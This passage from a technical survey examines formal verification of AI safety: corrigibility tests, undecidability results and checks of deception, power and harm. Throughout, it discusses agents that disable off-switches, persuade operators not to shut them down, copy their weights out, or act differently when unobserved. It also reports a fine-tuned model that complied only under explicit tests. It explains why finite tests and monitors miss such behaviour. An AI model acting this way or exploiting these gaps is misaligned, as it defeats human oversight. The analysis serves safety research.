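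The methods also need next-token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. When they don't, outsiders can only sample answers. Even with full access, two runs of BEAVER with the same settings gave different verdicts for 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because the software that runs the model returned slightly different probabilities each time.

If the model uses tools, the tree for a single answer is not enough, because each tool's reply becomes part of the text the model reads next.

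### A test of harm that always gives a verdict

All these certificates depend on a program that classifies text as harmful or harmless. BEAVER requires this test to be deterministic, to stop on every input and to read only the answer. For many kinds of harm, no such test is fully accurate. Whether a piece of code is secure is undecidable in general, so the experiments used a fixed set of rules. A "safe" verdict means that at least 90% of the model's answers pass these rules, but those answers may still contain vulnerabilities that the rules can't detect.

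Simple tests can flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones. In three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. This test would flag an answer that names a dangerous substance only to warn against it, and would miss dangerous instructions that avoid the listed words.

Their method also requires that harmful text stay harmful whatever follows it. A word list meets this requirement, but a classifier may not. For example, a classifier might rate the first half of a sentence as toxic for containing an insult, then rate the whole sentence as harmless for condemning that insult. Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an answer as toxic if the classifier gives any beginning of it a score of at least 0.5, so this harmless sentence would count as toxic.

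The results also depend on the threshold. In an earlier set of tests with 318 prompts, 243 were risky for Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.4 and 201 at 0.8. Each verdict is correct for its own definition of toxicity, but BEAVER cannot determine which definition is closest to what people mean by the word.

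## Corrigibility over a finite horizon, and arguments that alignment is undecidable

BEAVER's guarantees end after 32 tokens, but many alignment requirements concern everything an agent will ever do. One is corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no algorithm can check this property for every agent over unlimited time, but that a randomised test can check it efficiently over a limited number of steps. The impossibility result is correct, but the proof for the randomised test supports only a much weaker claim.

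### Five ranked rewards

Nayebi's definition builds on five conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. An assistant and a human interact for a number of rounds. In each round the assistant can act, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. It is corrigible if it meets these conditions in every round before shutdown:

- If either side chooses shutdown, the assistant shuts down for good.
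- The assistant never disables, hides or presses the off-switch, and never makes a move that reduces human control, on average, more than doing nothing would.
- Every sub-agent it creates meets the same conditions from then on.
- Within these limits, it does its task as well as it can.

To build such an agent, Nayebi gives it separate rewards for waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that success at the task can never make up for lying or acting without approval. An agent that maximises the weighted sum exactly is corrigible.

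Real agents learn their rewards approximately and plan imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the resulting chance of a violation over T rounds by the size of these errors, times a constant, times the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where γ is the discount factor. Without further measures, the proof needs γ to be below 1/3. At γ = 0.3, the factor is about 73,000 for 10 rounds and 12 billion for 20, so the bound soon exceeds 1 unless the errors are minute. Such an agent also values a reward ten rounds away at about 1/170,000 of an immediate one. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards. But a limit that applies equally to all rounds cannot help once γ reaches 1/2, because it shrinks the gain from waiting as much as the possible later losses.

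### Why no algorithm can check every agent

An attacker might overwrite the five rewards, so Nayebi also asks whether one can check an arbitrary modified agent. Proposition 4 shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

The proof takes any computer program and builds an agent that does nothing but run it internally until it halts. If the program halts, the agent takes a forbidden action, such as disabling its off-switch. The agent violates corrigibility exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. As with attack scripts, a search can confirm that an agent is unsafe but not that it is safe.

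Corollary 1 extends this to scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, for example by debating each other. Nayebi proves that even if an oversight protocol could answer some undecidable questions, the safety question would still be undecidable for agents that can consult the same protocol.

The corollary adds less than it seems to. By Nayebi's own analysis, a program that always stops can check the transcripts of the original debate and amplification protocols. Access to them therefore gives an agent no new computing power, and the corollary reduces to Proposition 4. A protocol that solved the halting problem could settle the safety question for every ordinary agent. The agents it could not judge would have to solve the halting problem too, which no physical computer can do. (Nayebi also assigns the violating agents to a class of undecidable problems that,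 by the argument given, contains the safe agents instead. The slip doesn't affect the undecidability.)

### The finite-horizon test

Proposition 5 limits the check to H steps, where H may grow only polynomially with the length of the agent's and environment's code. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island". The test works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulated environment for up to H steps. Record 1 if it violates corrigibility and 0 if it doesn't.
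2. Add random noise with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1/ε. This is a standard technique for hiding individual results, in case the runs use private data.
3. Repeat this N times, where N is proportional to ln(2/δ)/ε².
4. Answer "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

Here ε sets the level of privacy and 1 − δ is the confidence. The test simulates at most N × H steps, so doubling the horizon H doubles this maximum. As in other statistical model checking, the number of states doesn't affect it.

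However, Nayebi bounds the chance that the average is off by more than 1/2, which is too loose for a cutoff of 1/4. An agent that never violates corrigibility could score 0.4 and fail, while one that violates it in 70% of runs could score 0.2 and pass. About four times as many runs would shrink the error to 1/4, enough for the test to distinguish agents that never violate corrigibility from agents that do so in at least half of all runs.

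Proposition 5 is a much stronger claim, because it defines "safe" as a violation probability of exactly 0. An agent that disables its off-switch in one run out of ten is unsafe by this definition, yet with enough runs the test will almost always pass it. No number of runs can establish that the risk is exactly zero, and even distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from no risk takes about 22 million runs with noise of typical size 1, compared with about 3,000 without noise.

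Probably no algorithm can efficiently decide whether a policy is perfectly safe. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, sketches a proof that this problem is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, that proof could be one input that makes the policy misbehave.

The same idea applies to Nayebi's agents. Suppose the environment tosses 100 coins, and the agent disables its off-switch if the results satisfy a logical formula. If only one combination of results satisfies it, the risk is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Deciding whether the risk is exactly zero means deciding whether any combination satisfies the formula, which is an NP-complete problem. If Proposition 5 held as stated, randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt.

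### What the zero-knowledge proof adds

Nayebi adds that the test has a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier of a claim without revealing anything else. Such a proof would be useful to a company that wants to keep its model secret. In Nayebi's protocol, however, the prover sends no messages. The verifier publishes its random numbers and runs the sampling test alone.

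The protocol involves no messages, so none can leak anything. But the verifier needs the complete agent and environment to run the test, so the protocol doesn't keep the weights secret from it. To protect them, the company would have to run the test itself and supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the test correctly on a particular set of weights. Nayebi doesn't construct such a proof.

### What the test takes for granted

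Even the weaker result, that sampling can distinguish zero risk from large risk, requires a program that simulates the whole environment, including the people who approve actions and press the switch. The agent must also behave the same way in the simulation as it does in use, and a model that recognises tests may not.

The test also needs a program that recognises a violation in a record of H steps. A disabled off-switch is easy to recognise. It is harder to tell whether a move reduces human control on average, because that depends on what else could have happened, which a single record doesn't show.

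The condition on sub-agents is the hardest to check. If the agent creates a sub-agent in the last step before the horizon, deciding whether this was a violation requires deciding whether the sub-agent will be corrigible in all later rounds. If the number of those rounds is unlimited, this is undecidable by Proposition 4. A workable test therefore needs a simpler rule, such as a ban on all sub-agents except exact copies of an approved program. Nayebi's own design comes close to this by having every sub-agent inherit the five rewards unchanged.

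### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the argument behind Proposition 4. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, a property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. One such property is never printing a certain password. Given any program M, one can write another that runs M silently and then prints the password. The new program has the property exactly if M never halts, so an algorithm that decided the property would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

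Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such results leave possible. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper may admit or reject a program only on evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
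| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A finite run can't show whether a program follows the last rule, because a program that hasn't answered a request yet may still do so, and one that has answered every request so far may not answer the next.

Any sound set of rules for certifying safety also fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Sound rules can't certify such a program, so it searches forever and never performs the operation.

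A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly, though. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for extending operating-system kernels, admits only the extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Whether a program will still be safe after its next rewrite is undecidable in general, for much the same reason as whether it is safe now. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and argues that AI supervisors don't help because any supervisor strong enough to catch violations is itself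 unverifiable.

The conclusion about lasting certificates does not follow from the theorem, which only rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs. For example, if a robot rewrites its route planner every night but cannot alter the routine that caps its speed, one proof about the cap covers every future version, even though the robot's behaviour keeps changing.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a similar unsupported inference. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for large n, no fixed formal theory can prove that a particular record both complies with a policy and has complexity above n. This doesn't show that compliance is hard to prove, because the complexity claim is unprovable by itself. If the policy is a speed limit, a verifier can check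 compliance by reading the recorded speed, however random the rest of the record is.

### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no algorithm can judge arbitrary AI systems. They propose using parts with proven properties to build systems that an algorithm can judge. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a judge program assess each output.

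They concede that this is intractable. With 300 bits, there are already more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. As a practical alternative, they have the judge program assess each output while the system is running, and a filter replaces every rejected output with a harmless default.

An agent that calls the network in a loop might never halt, so there may be no output to judge. Melo and colleagues therefore want a step counter or a similar mechanism to force the agent into a final state. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. They also suggest a reward that falls the longer the agent runs. This would give the agent a reason to shut itself down, which Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility rule out.

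Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. A finite sequence of parts that halt will also halt, but a combination of harmless parts may be harmful. For example, a program that reads a password file and a program that sends emails can each be harmless alone but leak passwords together. The filter is the only operation they give that preserves good behaviour, and it is only as reliable as its judge.

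Gumbau Mezquita agrees that one can, in principle, check any single finite system, but replies that this isn't enough for a system that can turn itself into another, because the guarantee would have to cover all finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot published a proof in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures.

However, a system on a fixed computer cannot turn into every finite system. Its code is part of the computer's memory, so rewriting that code only moves the computer between finitely many possible states. The reply is stronger for a system that can keep acquiring more computers.

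### Decidable but expensive

A time limit makes all of Pérez-Acle's rules decidable, because one can run the program until the limit. But a checker that reads the code and is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as running the program. For any checker, one can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the time limit, the program has time to do this, and the prediction is wrong.

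This amount of computation is acceptable for one run of one deterministic program. But without a time limit, checking a program with 100 bits of memory can take about 10³⁰ steps, because the program can run that long before it has to repeat a state.

Checking every possible input can also take exponential time, which is the point of Yao's coNP-completeness result. Yao claims the problem remains as hard if one tolerates a small error rate, but the theorem requires this tolerance to be smaller than the lowest nonzero error rate a policy can have. With 100-bit inputs that are all equally likely, that lowest rate is again about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Sampling can check whether a policy meets a much larger tolerance, such as one in a million.

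Yao replies that random inputs are the wrong test. A capable system with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations where its safeguards fail, so every deployment could become the worst case. This is a good reason not to rely on sampling alone. But coNP-completeness also describes a worst case, the policy that is hardest to verify, and a developer can choose one that is easier to verify.

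*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites further results showing that verifying simple properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks and EXPSPACE-complete for one simplified type of transformer. The hardest cases for that transformer need exponential memory. Großmann argues that general guarantees of alignment are out of reach, but acknowledges that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

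### What the theorems range over

Much of the dispute comes from theorems about different sets of systems:

| Result | Systems | Runs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | All programs | All inputs, unlimited time | Undecidable |
| Nayebi's Proposition 4 | All agents in all environments | Unlimited time | Undecidable |
| Gap problem | Automata with 15 states | Inputs of any length | Undecidable |
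| Yao's theorem | All policies of a flexible type | All inputs of a fixed length | coNP-complete |
| Pérez-Acle's time limit | All programs | One run of T steps | Decidable in about T steps |

The undecidability of the gap problem is in one way the most troubling of these results, because it holds even for very small machines, as long as the input can be of any length. Rice's theorem and Proposition 4 require programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has.

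None of these theorems rules out checking one known, finite system over a fixed number of steps. Whether this is enough depends on who chooses the system. A developer can pick a design that is easy to verify, but an attacker who modifies an agent can pick one that is hard to verify, and then the only safe response is to reject any agent that can't be verified. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict agents in this way, and therefore turns to statistical guarantees over a limited horizon.

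### Harm after the horizon

A check of H steps gives no information about step H + 1. One of Pérez-Acle's programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It passed every test of up to a million steps, but it would also have passed if the conjecture first failed at a much larger number.

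Such long delays are rare in programs not designed to have them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But an attacker who knows H can easily write a program that waits until the test is over.

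A developer can respond by stopping the agent after H steps and restarting it from its initial state. If the risk per session is at most 0.001, the risk over 100 sessions is at most 0.1. This calculation requires the environment to be reset too. Files, sent messages and running sub-agents remain after a restart, so the second session may begin in a situation the test never covered.

Some delayed harm begins with an act that a test can detect. If an agent copies its weights to an outside server at step 50, it may do no damage until step 50,000, but the test can count the copying itself as a violation. Under Nayebi's definition, disabling the off-switch is likewise a violation, even if nobody needs the switch for a year. Counting such acts as violations protects only against acts that someone thought to prohibit. If the agent writes a program with a subtle flaw that causes an accident years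 later, its first H steps may contain nothing that looks wrong.

Großmann points out that there is no obvious horizon if one judges alignment by eventual consequences. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, as its users wished. If transformers later caused serious harm to society, one could call the system misaligned in retrospect, although nobody could have known this at the time.

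For a system with a known model, a supermartingale certificate can avoid the cutoff, as the three numbers did for the delivery robot. Nobody has such a model for a language-model agent that deals with people and the internet. Nayebi has in mind the horizons of current safety tests, which cover thousands of tokens. An agent that works for several hours can exceed that length early in its first task.

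## Which alignment requirements can be written in a checkable form

Every check described so far relies on labels such as "unsafe" or "violation". A camera can show whether a robot has dropped a parcel, but no sensor shows whether an assistant has deceived someone. For several alignment requirements, supplying the label is harder than checking the formula. The table gives a first attempt at six requirements, with an arbitrary limit of 1,000 steps:

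| Requirement | Formula | What the labels must record |
|---|---|---|
| Stop within 5 steps of a shutdown request | P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 late ] | When somebody asked, and whether the agent has stopped |
| Ask before an irreversible action | P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 (irreversible ∧ ¬permitted) ] | Which actions are irreversible, and what people have permitted |
| Behave alike whether or not observed | P [ F harm ] differs by at most 0.01 between the two cases | Harm, and whether anyone is observing |
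| Do not deceive | P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 deceives ] | What the agent believes and intends, and what its listener believes |
| Do not gain excess power | P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 excess ] | What the agent could achieve from each state |
| Cause no harm | P≤0.001 [ F≤1000 caused_harm ] | Harm, and what would have happened otherwise |

Five of the six formulas are reachability properties, which a model checker can decide in polynomial time if the MDP is finite, its probabilities are known, and it has all the labels. The exception is the third formula, which compares two groups of runs. The last three also involve comparisons, but these are built into the labels.

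### Stopping and asking first

A state is "late" if someone asked the agent to shut down more than five steps ago and it is still running. Each state therefore has to include the number of steps since the request, up to the point where it counts as late, which multiplies the number of states by at most eight. People can request a shutdown at any time, so their requests are choices in the MDP, and the bound has to hold for every possible timing.

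An agent that disconnects its off-switch satisfies this formula, because no shutdown request ever reaches it. A second formula can limit the chance that it tampers with the switch. But an agent that talks its operators out of using the switch satisfies both formulas, so the shutdown requirement depends partly on the ban on deception.

A program can calculate from the model which actions are irreversible. An action is irreversible if it may lead to a state from which the agent cannot return, whatever it does next. In the delivery robot's model, this includes finishing the job as well as having an accident. Every move may finish the job, so the robot would need permission for every move. Adding detail to the model makes the problem worse. If the state includes the date, no action is reversible. Somebody therefore has to list the losses that matter, and the formula covers only those.

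### Comparing an observed and an unobserved agent

A hyperproperty is a property that compares several runs of a system. Many examples come from computer security, where outsiders must not be able to infer a secret from a program's behaviour. A similar requirement for an AI agent is that its behaviour must not reveal whether anyone is observing it.

PCTL can only compare each probability with a fixed number. A PCTL formula can require a risk of at most 0.01 in both cases, which guarantees that the two risks differ by at most 0.01. But it would also reject an agent whose risk is 0.3 in both cases, even though that agent is consistent.

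Suppose an agent has the following probabilities at each step:

| | Keeps working | Does harm | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.98 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 |
| Unobserved | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0.0195 |

The chance that it ever does harm is 0.0002 / 0.02 = 0.01 if someone observes it and 0.0005 / 0.02 = 0.025 if nobody does. The difference is 0.015, so the agent violates the requirement. Within k steps, the difference is

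0.015 × (1 − 0.98ᵏ)

This is at most 0.01 for up to 54 steps and exceeds that from the 55th step on. An audit of 50-step sessions would therefore pass an agent that fails over unlimited time.

For a known finite chain, this check takes two ordinary calculations and a subtraction. More complicated hyperproperties, such as "at every step, both copies are in a harmful state or neither is", need a chain of pairs, with one state for every combination of the two copies' states. The three-state example would have 9 pairs, and a model with a million states would have a trillion.

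Equal chances of harm don't imply equal behaviour. An agent might leak data when unobserved and break equipment when observed, with the same probability. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, introduce a logic that can rule this out. It can express the requirement that, at every step, the observation signal gives no extra information about what the agent will do next:

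P ( G [ P(next action | full history) = P(next action | history without the signal) ] ) = 1

Checking the full logic is undecidable even for Markov chains, but Carelli and Finkbeiner prove that a fragment containing this formula can be checked in polynomial time. The fragment allows only equalities between probabilities and comparisons with 1, so it excludes a tolerance of 0.01. This seriously limits its use for neural policies, whose probabilities are rarely exactly equal in two different situations.

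### Adding a user who makes choices

If a user also makes choices, the comparison has to cover everything the user might do. The logic HyperPCTL, which Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, extended from Markov chains to MDPs, does this with "schedulers". A scheduler is a rule for making the choices that a model leaves open, possibly at random and depending on the past. The learned policy is already part of the model here, so the scheduler represents the user. In HyperPCTL, the requirement becomes

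∀σ ∀s(σ) ∀s′(σ): (observed_s ∧ unobserved_s′) ⇒ P(F harm_s) − P(F harm_s′) ≤ 0.01

together with the same formula for the opposite difference. It says that for every scheduler σ, and for every observed starting state s and unobserved starting state s′, the first risk exceeds the second by at most 0.01.

For ordinary reachability questions, it is enough to check the finitely many deterministic schedulers without memory, but this is not enough for HyperPCTL. Suppose a user can repeatedly choose "wait" or "go", and "go" leads to a target. A scheduler that always waits reaches the target with probability 0, and one that always goes reaches it with probability 1. A scheduler without memory that goes with some positive probability at each step also reaches it with probability 1. A scheduler with memory can reach it with probability exactly 1/2 by tossing a coin at the first step and, if the result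 is "wait", waiting forever. A HyperPCTL formula can state that some scheduler achieves exactly 1/2, and checking only the finite list would miss that scheduler.

Ábrahám and colleagues prove that checking HyperPCTL on MDPs is undecidable in general. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same for their logic PHL, which can also compare individual runs. Both proofs rely on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic automaton that reads infinite words, whether some word has a positive chance of making it visit its accepting states infinitely often.

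In the proofs, a scheduler chooses the letters. A scheduler normally sees the state, which would make it too powerful, but a hyperproperty can require it to make the same choices on all runs. The scheduler then can't react to chance events and has to follow a fixed sequence of letters, as the blind attacker does in the gap problem.

A fair comparison of observed and unobserved behaviour requires such a script. For example, the delivery robot's customer chooses between careful and fast, which gives a risk of 0.25 or 0.375. If the customer always chooses careful when the robot is observed and fast when it is not, the risks differ by 0.125. The HyperPCTL formula is then false even if being observed has no effect on the robot itself.

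PHL can avoid this by comparing only pairs of schedulers that send the same messages on all runs, but this version is undecidable. If the agent never does harm when observed, the question becomes whether any script gives the unobserved agent a chance of harm above 0.01, which is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata. Limiting the number of messages makes the question decidable again.

### Restrictions that make the comparison decidable

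Ábrahám and colleagues restrict schedulers to deterministic choices that depend only on the current state, so an algorithm can try every scheduler. For formulas that begin with "for all schedulers" and contain no other scheduler quantifier, the problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. Their program took 43 minutes to check whether running time leaks an encryption key in a model with 112 states. The slowest test, on a model with 20 states but 404 transitions, took almost 17 hours.

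A guarantee of this kind doesn't cover a user who asks politely twice and then makes a threat, unless the state records how often the user has asked. Dimitrova and colleagues allow users with memory. To prove a formula about all users, they replace the two separate schedulers with one that sees both copies. This scheduler can do everything the separate ones could and more, so a formula that holds for it also holds for them. To refute a formula, they search for a counterexample among schedulers with limited memory. The two methods leave some formulas undecided.

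*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large class of formulas is decidable even when users have memory and can act randomly. These formulas compare sums of probabilities that can each be calculated separately on the original model. The method finds the highest and lowest risk for the observed agent and for the unobserved agent. The formula holds if neither agent's highest risk exceeds the other's lowest by more than 0.01. With one kind of harm and two starting states, this check takes polynomial time.

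The class contains the HyperPCTL formula above but not the version with matching messages. Gerlach and colleagues' method would therefore reject the consistent delivery robot, because a customer can choose differently in the two cases. But an agent that passes also satisfies the fairer version with matching messages, because the check covers all pairs of users, including those who send the same messages.

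Restricting users to deterministic choices without memory can make these problems harder. An example is deciding whether some user can make two risks exactly equal. A customer who tosses a coin once and then sticks to careful or fast can reach any risk between 0.25 and 0.375 by changing the coin's bias, so the lowest and highest risks determine the whole range. Without randomness or memory, the possible risks are isolated values, and there may be exponentially many of them. Gerlach and colleagues prove that the restricted problem is NP-complete, while the unrestricted one can be solved in polynomial time.

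### When only test results are available

All these methods need a model of the agent in both situations. With tests alone, one sees only the agent's behaviour under test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that such evidence cannot determine which norms an agent follows. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tests cover a finite set of interactions.
- An agent can respond to signs that it is being tested.
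- Two different sets of norms lead to the same behaviour in all the tested interactions and different behaviour elsewhere.

So no test in the set can distinguish the two, no matter how often it is repeated. The third assumption is nearly the same as this conclusion, so the theorem's importance depends on whether such pairs are plausible for real models.

Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that crosses a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a dangerous shortcut to save steps whenever it sees few guardrails. Both pass every test. Removing some guardrails from the tests would expose the second agent, but the tester would have to know that it responds to guardrails.

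Santos-Grueiro trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B to follow a rule whenever the prompt made it explicit that this was a test. The model complied perfectly when the test was explicit and less reliably when it was only implied. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model whose compliance depends on how clearly a test is signaled, but not how often this happens by accident.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

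V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any response between tests and real use, and I is the information that the agent's input gives about whether it is in a test. The bound guarantees a difference of at most 0.01 only if I is at most 0.00005 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If tests and real use are equally common, an input that always reveals whether the agent is in a test carries 0.69 nats, which makes the bound useless.

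If the best possible detector could correctly classify at most 50.5% of inputs in an equal mixture of tests and real use, the probability of harm could differ by at most 0.01 between the two. The models that Li and colleagues tested did much better than chance at this task, so current tests are far from meeting this condition.

Access to the weights helps because one can give the model the same request with and without a particular sign that it is being tested. Suppose BEAVER bounds the probability of a harmful answer between 0.010 and 0.014 with the sign and between 0.012 and 0.018 without it. The probabilities then differ by at most 0.008. This proves the requirement for that one request and sign, but not for signs that nobody thought to remove.

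### Deception depends on beliefs and intentions

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023. An agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not itself believe. The definition treats beliefs as patterns of behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. An agent intends an effect if it would have been content to act differently had the effect been certain to happen anyway.

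Suppose the delivery robot tells a customer that a damaged parcel is intact. The model can label the statement as false, but the robot may have a broken sensor. To find out what it believes, one can compare runs where it detects damage with runs where it doesn't. If it steers only damaged parcels away from the inspection desk, it acts as though it knows about the damage. To test its intention, one can check whether it still makes the statement to a customer who already thinks the parcel is intact.

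The belief test is a hyperproperty, and one can calculate its result for a fixed policy in a small finite model. The intention test also requires knowing which alternatives the robot would have accepted, and therefore what it is trying to achieve. A trained network contains no explicit list of its goals, and different goals can explain the same behaviour.

A simpler label such as "said something false" would count honest mistakes as deception and miss a robot that truthfully says "nobody has reported any damage" to mislead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note a similar problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with a rule against advice that an AI system "believes" to be harmful. Checking that rule requires reliably extracting the system's beliefs, which is difficult if the system is a black box.

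### Power depends on what an agent could do

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a formal definition of power in 2021. The power of a state is the agent's average ability to achieve a goal from there, over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward that a goal assigns to state s, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s, and γ is the discount factor. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

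Suppose a robot at a junction can enter one of three rooms, where it then has to stay. For each goal, the rewards of the rooms are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The best of the three is 3/4 on average, so the junction has a power of 3/4. If two of the doors are locked, the power is 1/2. A key to those doors therefore raises the robot's power even if the robot never uses it.

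A robot's power depends partly on the rooms it could have entered but didn't, which a run doesn't record. In a finite MDP, one can estimate the power of every state by solving the model for a sample of goals, then label the states above some limit as "excess". The requirement that the robot avoid excess power can then be written as an ordinary PCTL formula.

The limit and the range of goals are harder to choose. A robot that must deliver a parcel behind a locked door needs the key, so a ban on any increase in power would prevent the delivery. Nayebi compares an action with doing nothing, but this comparison can also forbid useful actions. Turner and colleagues' measure covers only the agent's own options. A robot that locks people in a room may gain no power by this measure, so a safety rule should also limit how far the people's power falls.

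### Causing harm

The formula in the table needs a label for harm that the agent caused, rather than any harm that occurs. A medical robot may be present when a patient dies of an illness the robot could not treat. Under a simple formula such as P≤0.001 [ F harm ], the robot would count as unsafe.

One remedy is to compare the agent's policy with an alternative. Dimitrova and colleagues give the example of a driver who enters the opposite lane when another car is approaching. Their PHL formula compares two ways of driving that differ only in this manoeuvre, to check whether it makes an accident more likely.

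This comparison works for overall risk but not for individual cases. Suppose a treatment lowers the share of patients who die from 10% to 6%. The treatment may have killed nobody, or all of the 6% may be people who would have survived without it. Both possibilities fit the same two probabilities, and an MDP contains no information about which is true. A model that does must specify how the same patient would have fared with and without the treatment.

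People also have to agree on what counts as harm. Großmann gives the example of researchers who tried to rid language models of gender bias. They removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to judge which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

Labels can be narrower when a system has a narrow use. For a medical research system, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting the disease-causing potency of the molecules it proposes. A model checker can use such a limit, but the limit covers only one kind of harm.

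### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees of this kind to advanced AI. They define a "guaranteed safe" system as one with three components: a world model that describes the system's effects, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof of perfect safety.

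They argue that testing is not enough for systems that could do great damage. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Theory can make a large difference in engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but later, fewer than 0.4% failed per decade.

Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. He gives the small example of a program that extracts an algorithm for adding numbers from a neural network. The researchers then proved the algorithm correct for all numbers. But unlike "harm", addition has an exact specification.

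Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive an AI system's effects on the world. Even with such rules, the program would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Engineers have known about these limits for decades. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks that many papers on it substantially overclaim.

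Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 0.905 for 100 steps but 0.00005 for 10,000. The reply therefore works for short tasks or extremely accurate models, but gives almost no assurance for long-running agents.

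Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people may be unable to inspect a model inside a neural network. They concede that a model of human behaviour probably can't be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a set of things that people might do and requiring safety for all of them, the same worst-case approach as for the delivery robot's customer. This is sound if the set is complete, but if it includes every foolish or hostile action, there may be no useful system that meets the limit.

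Defenders of world models reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write down a world model, though the safety guarantee still depends on the model's assumptions.

Writing a correct specification is a separate obstacle. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language. Many of the wrong translations were valid formulas with a different meaning. A verifier could prove that a policy satisfies such a formula and give false assurance.

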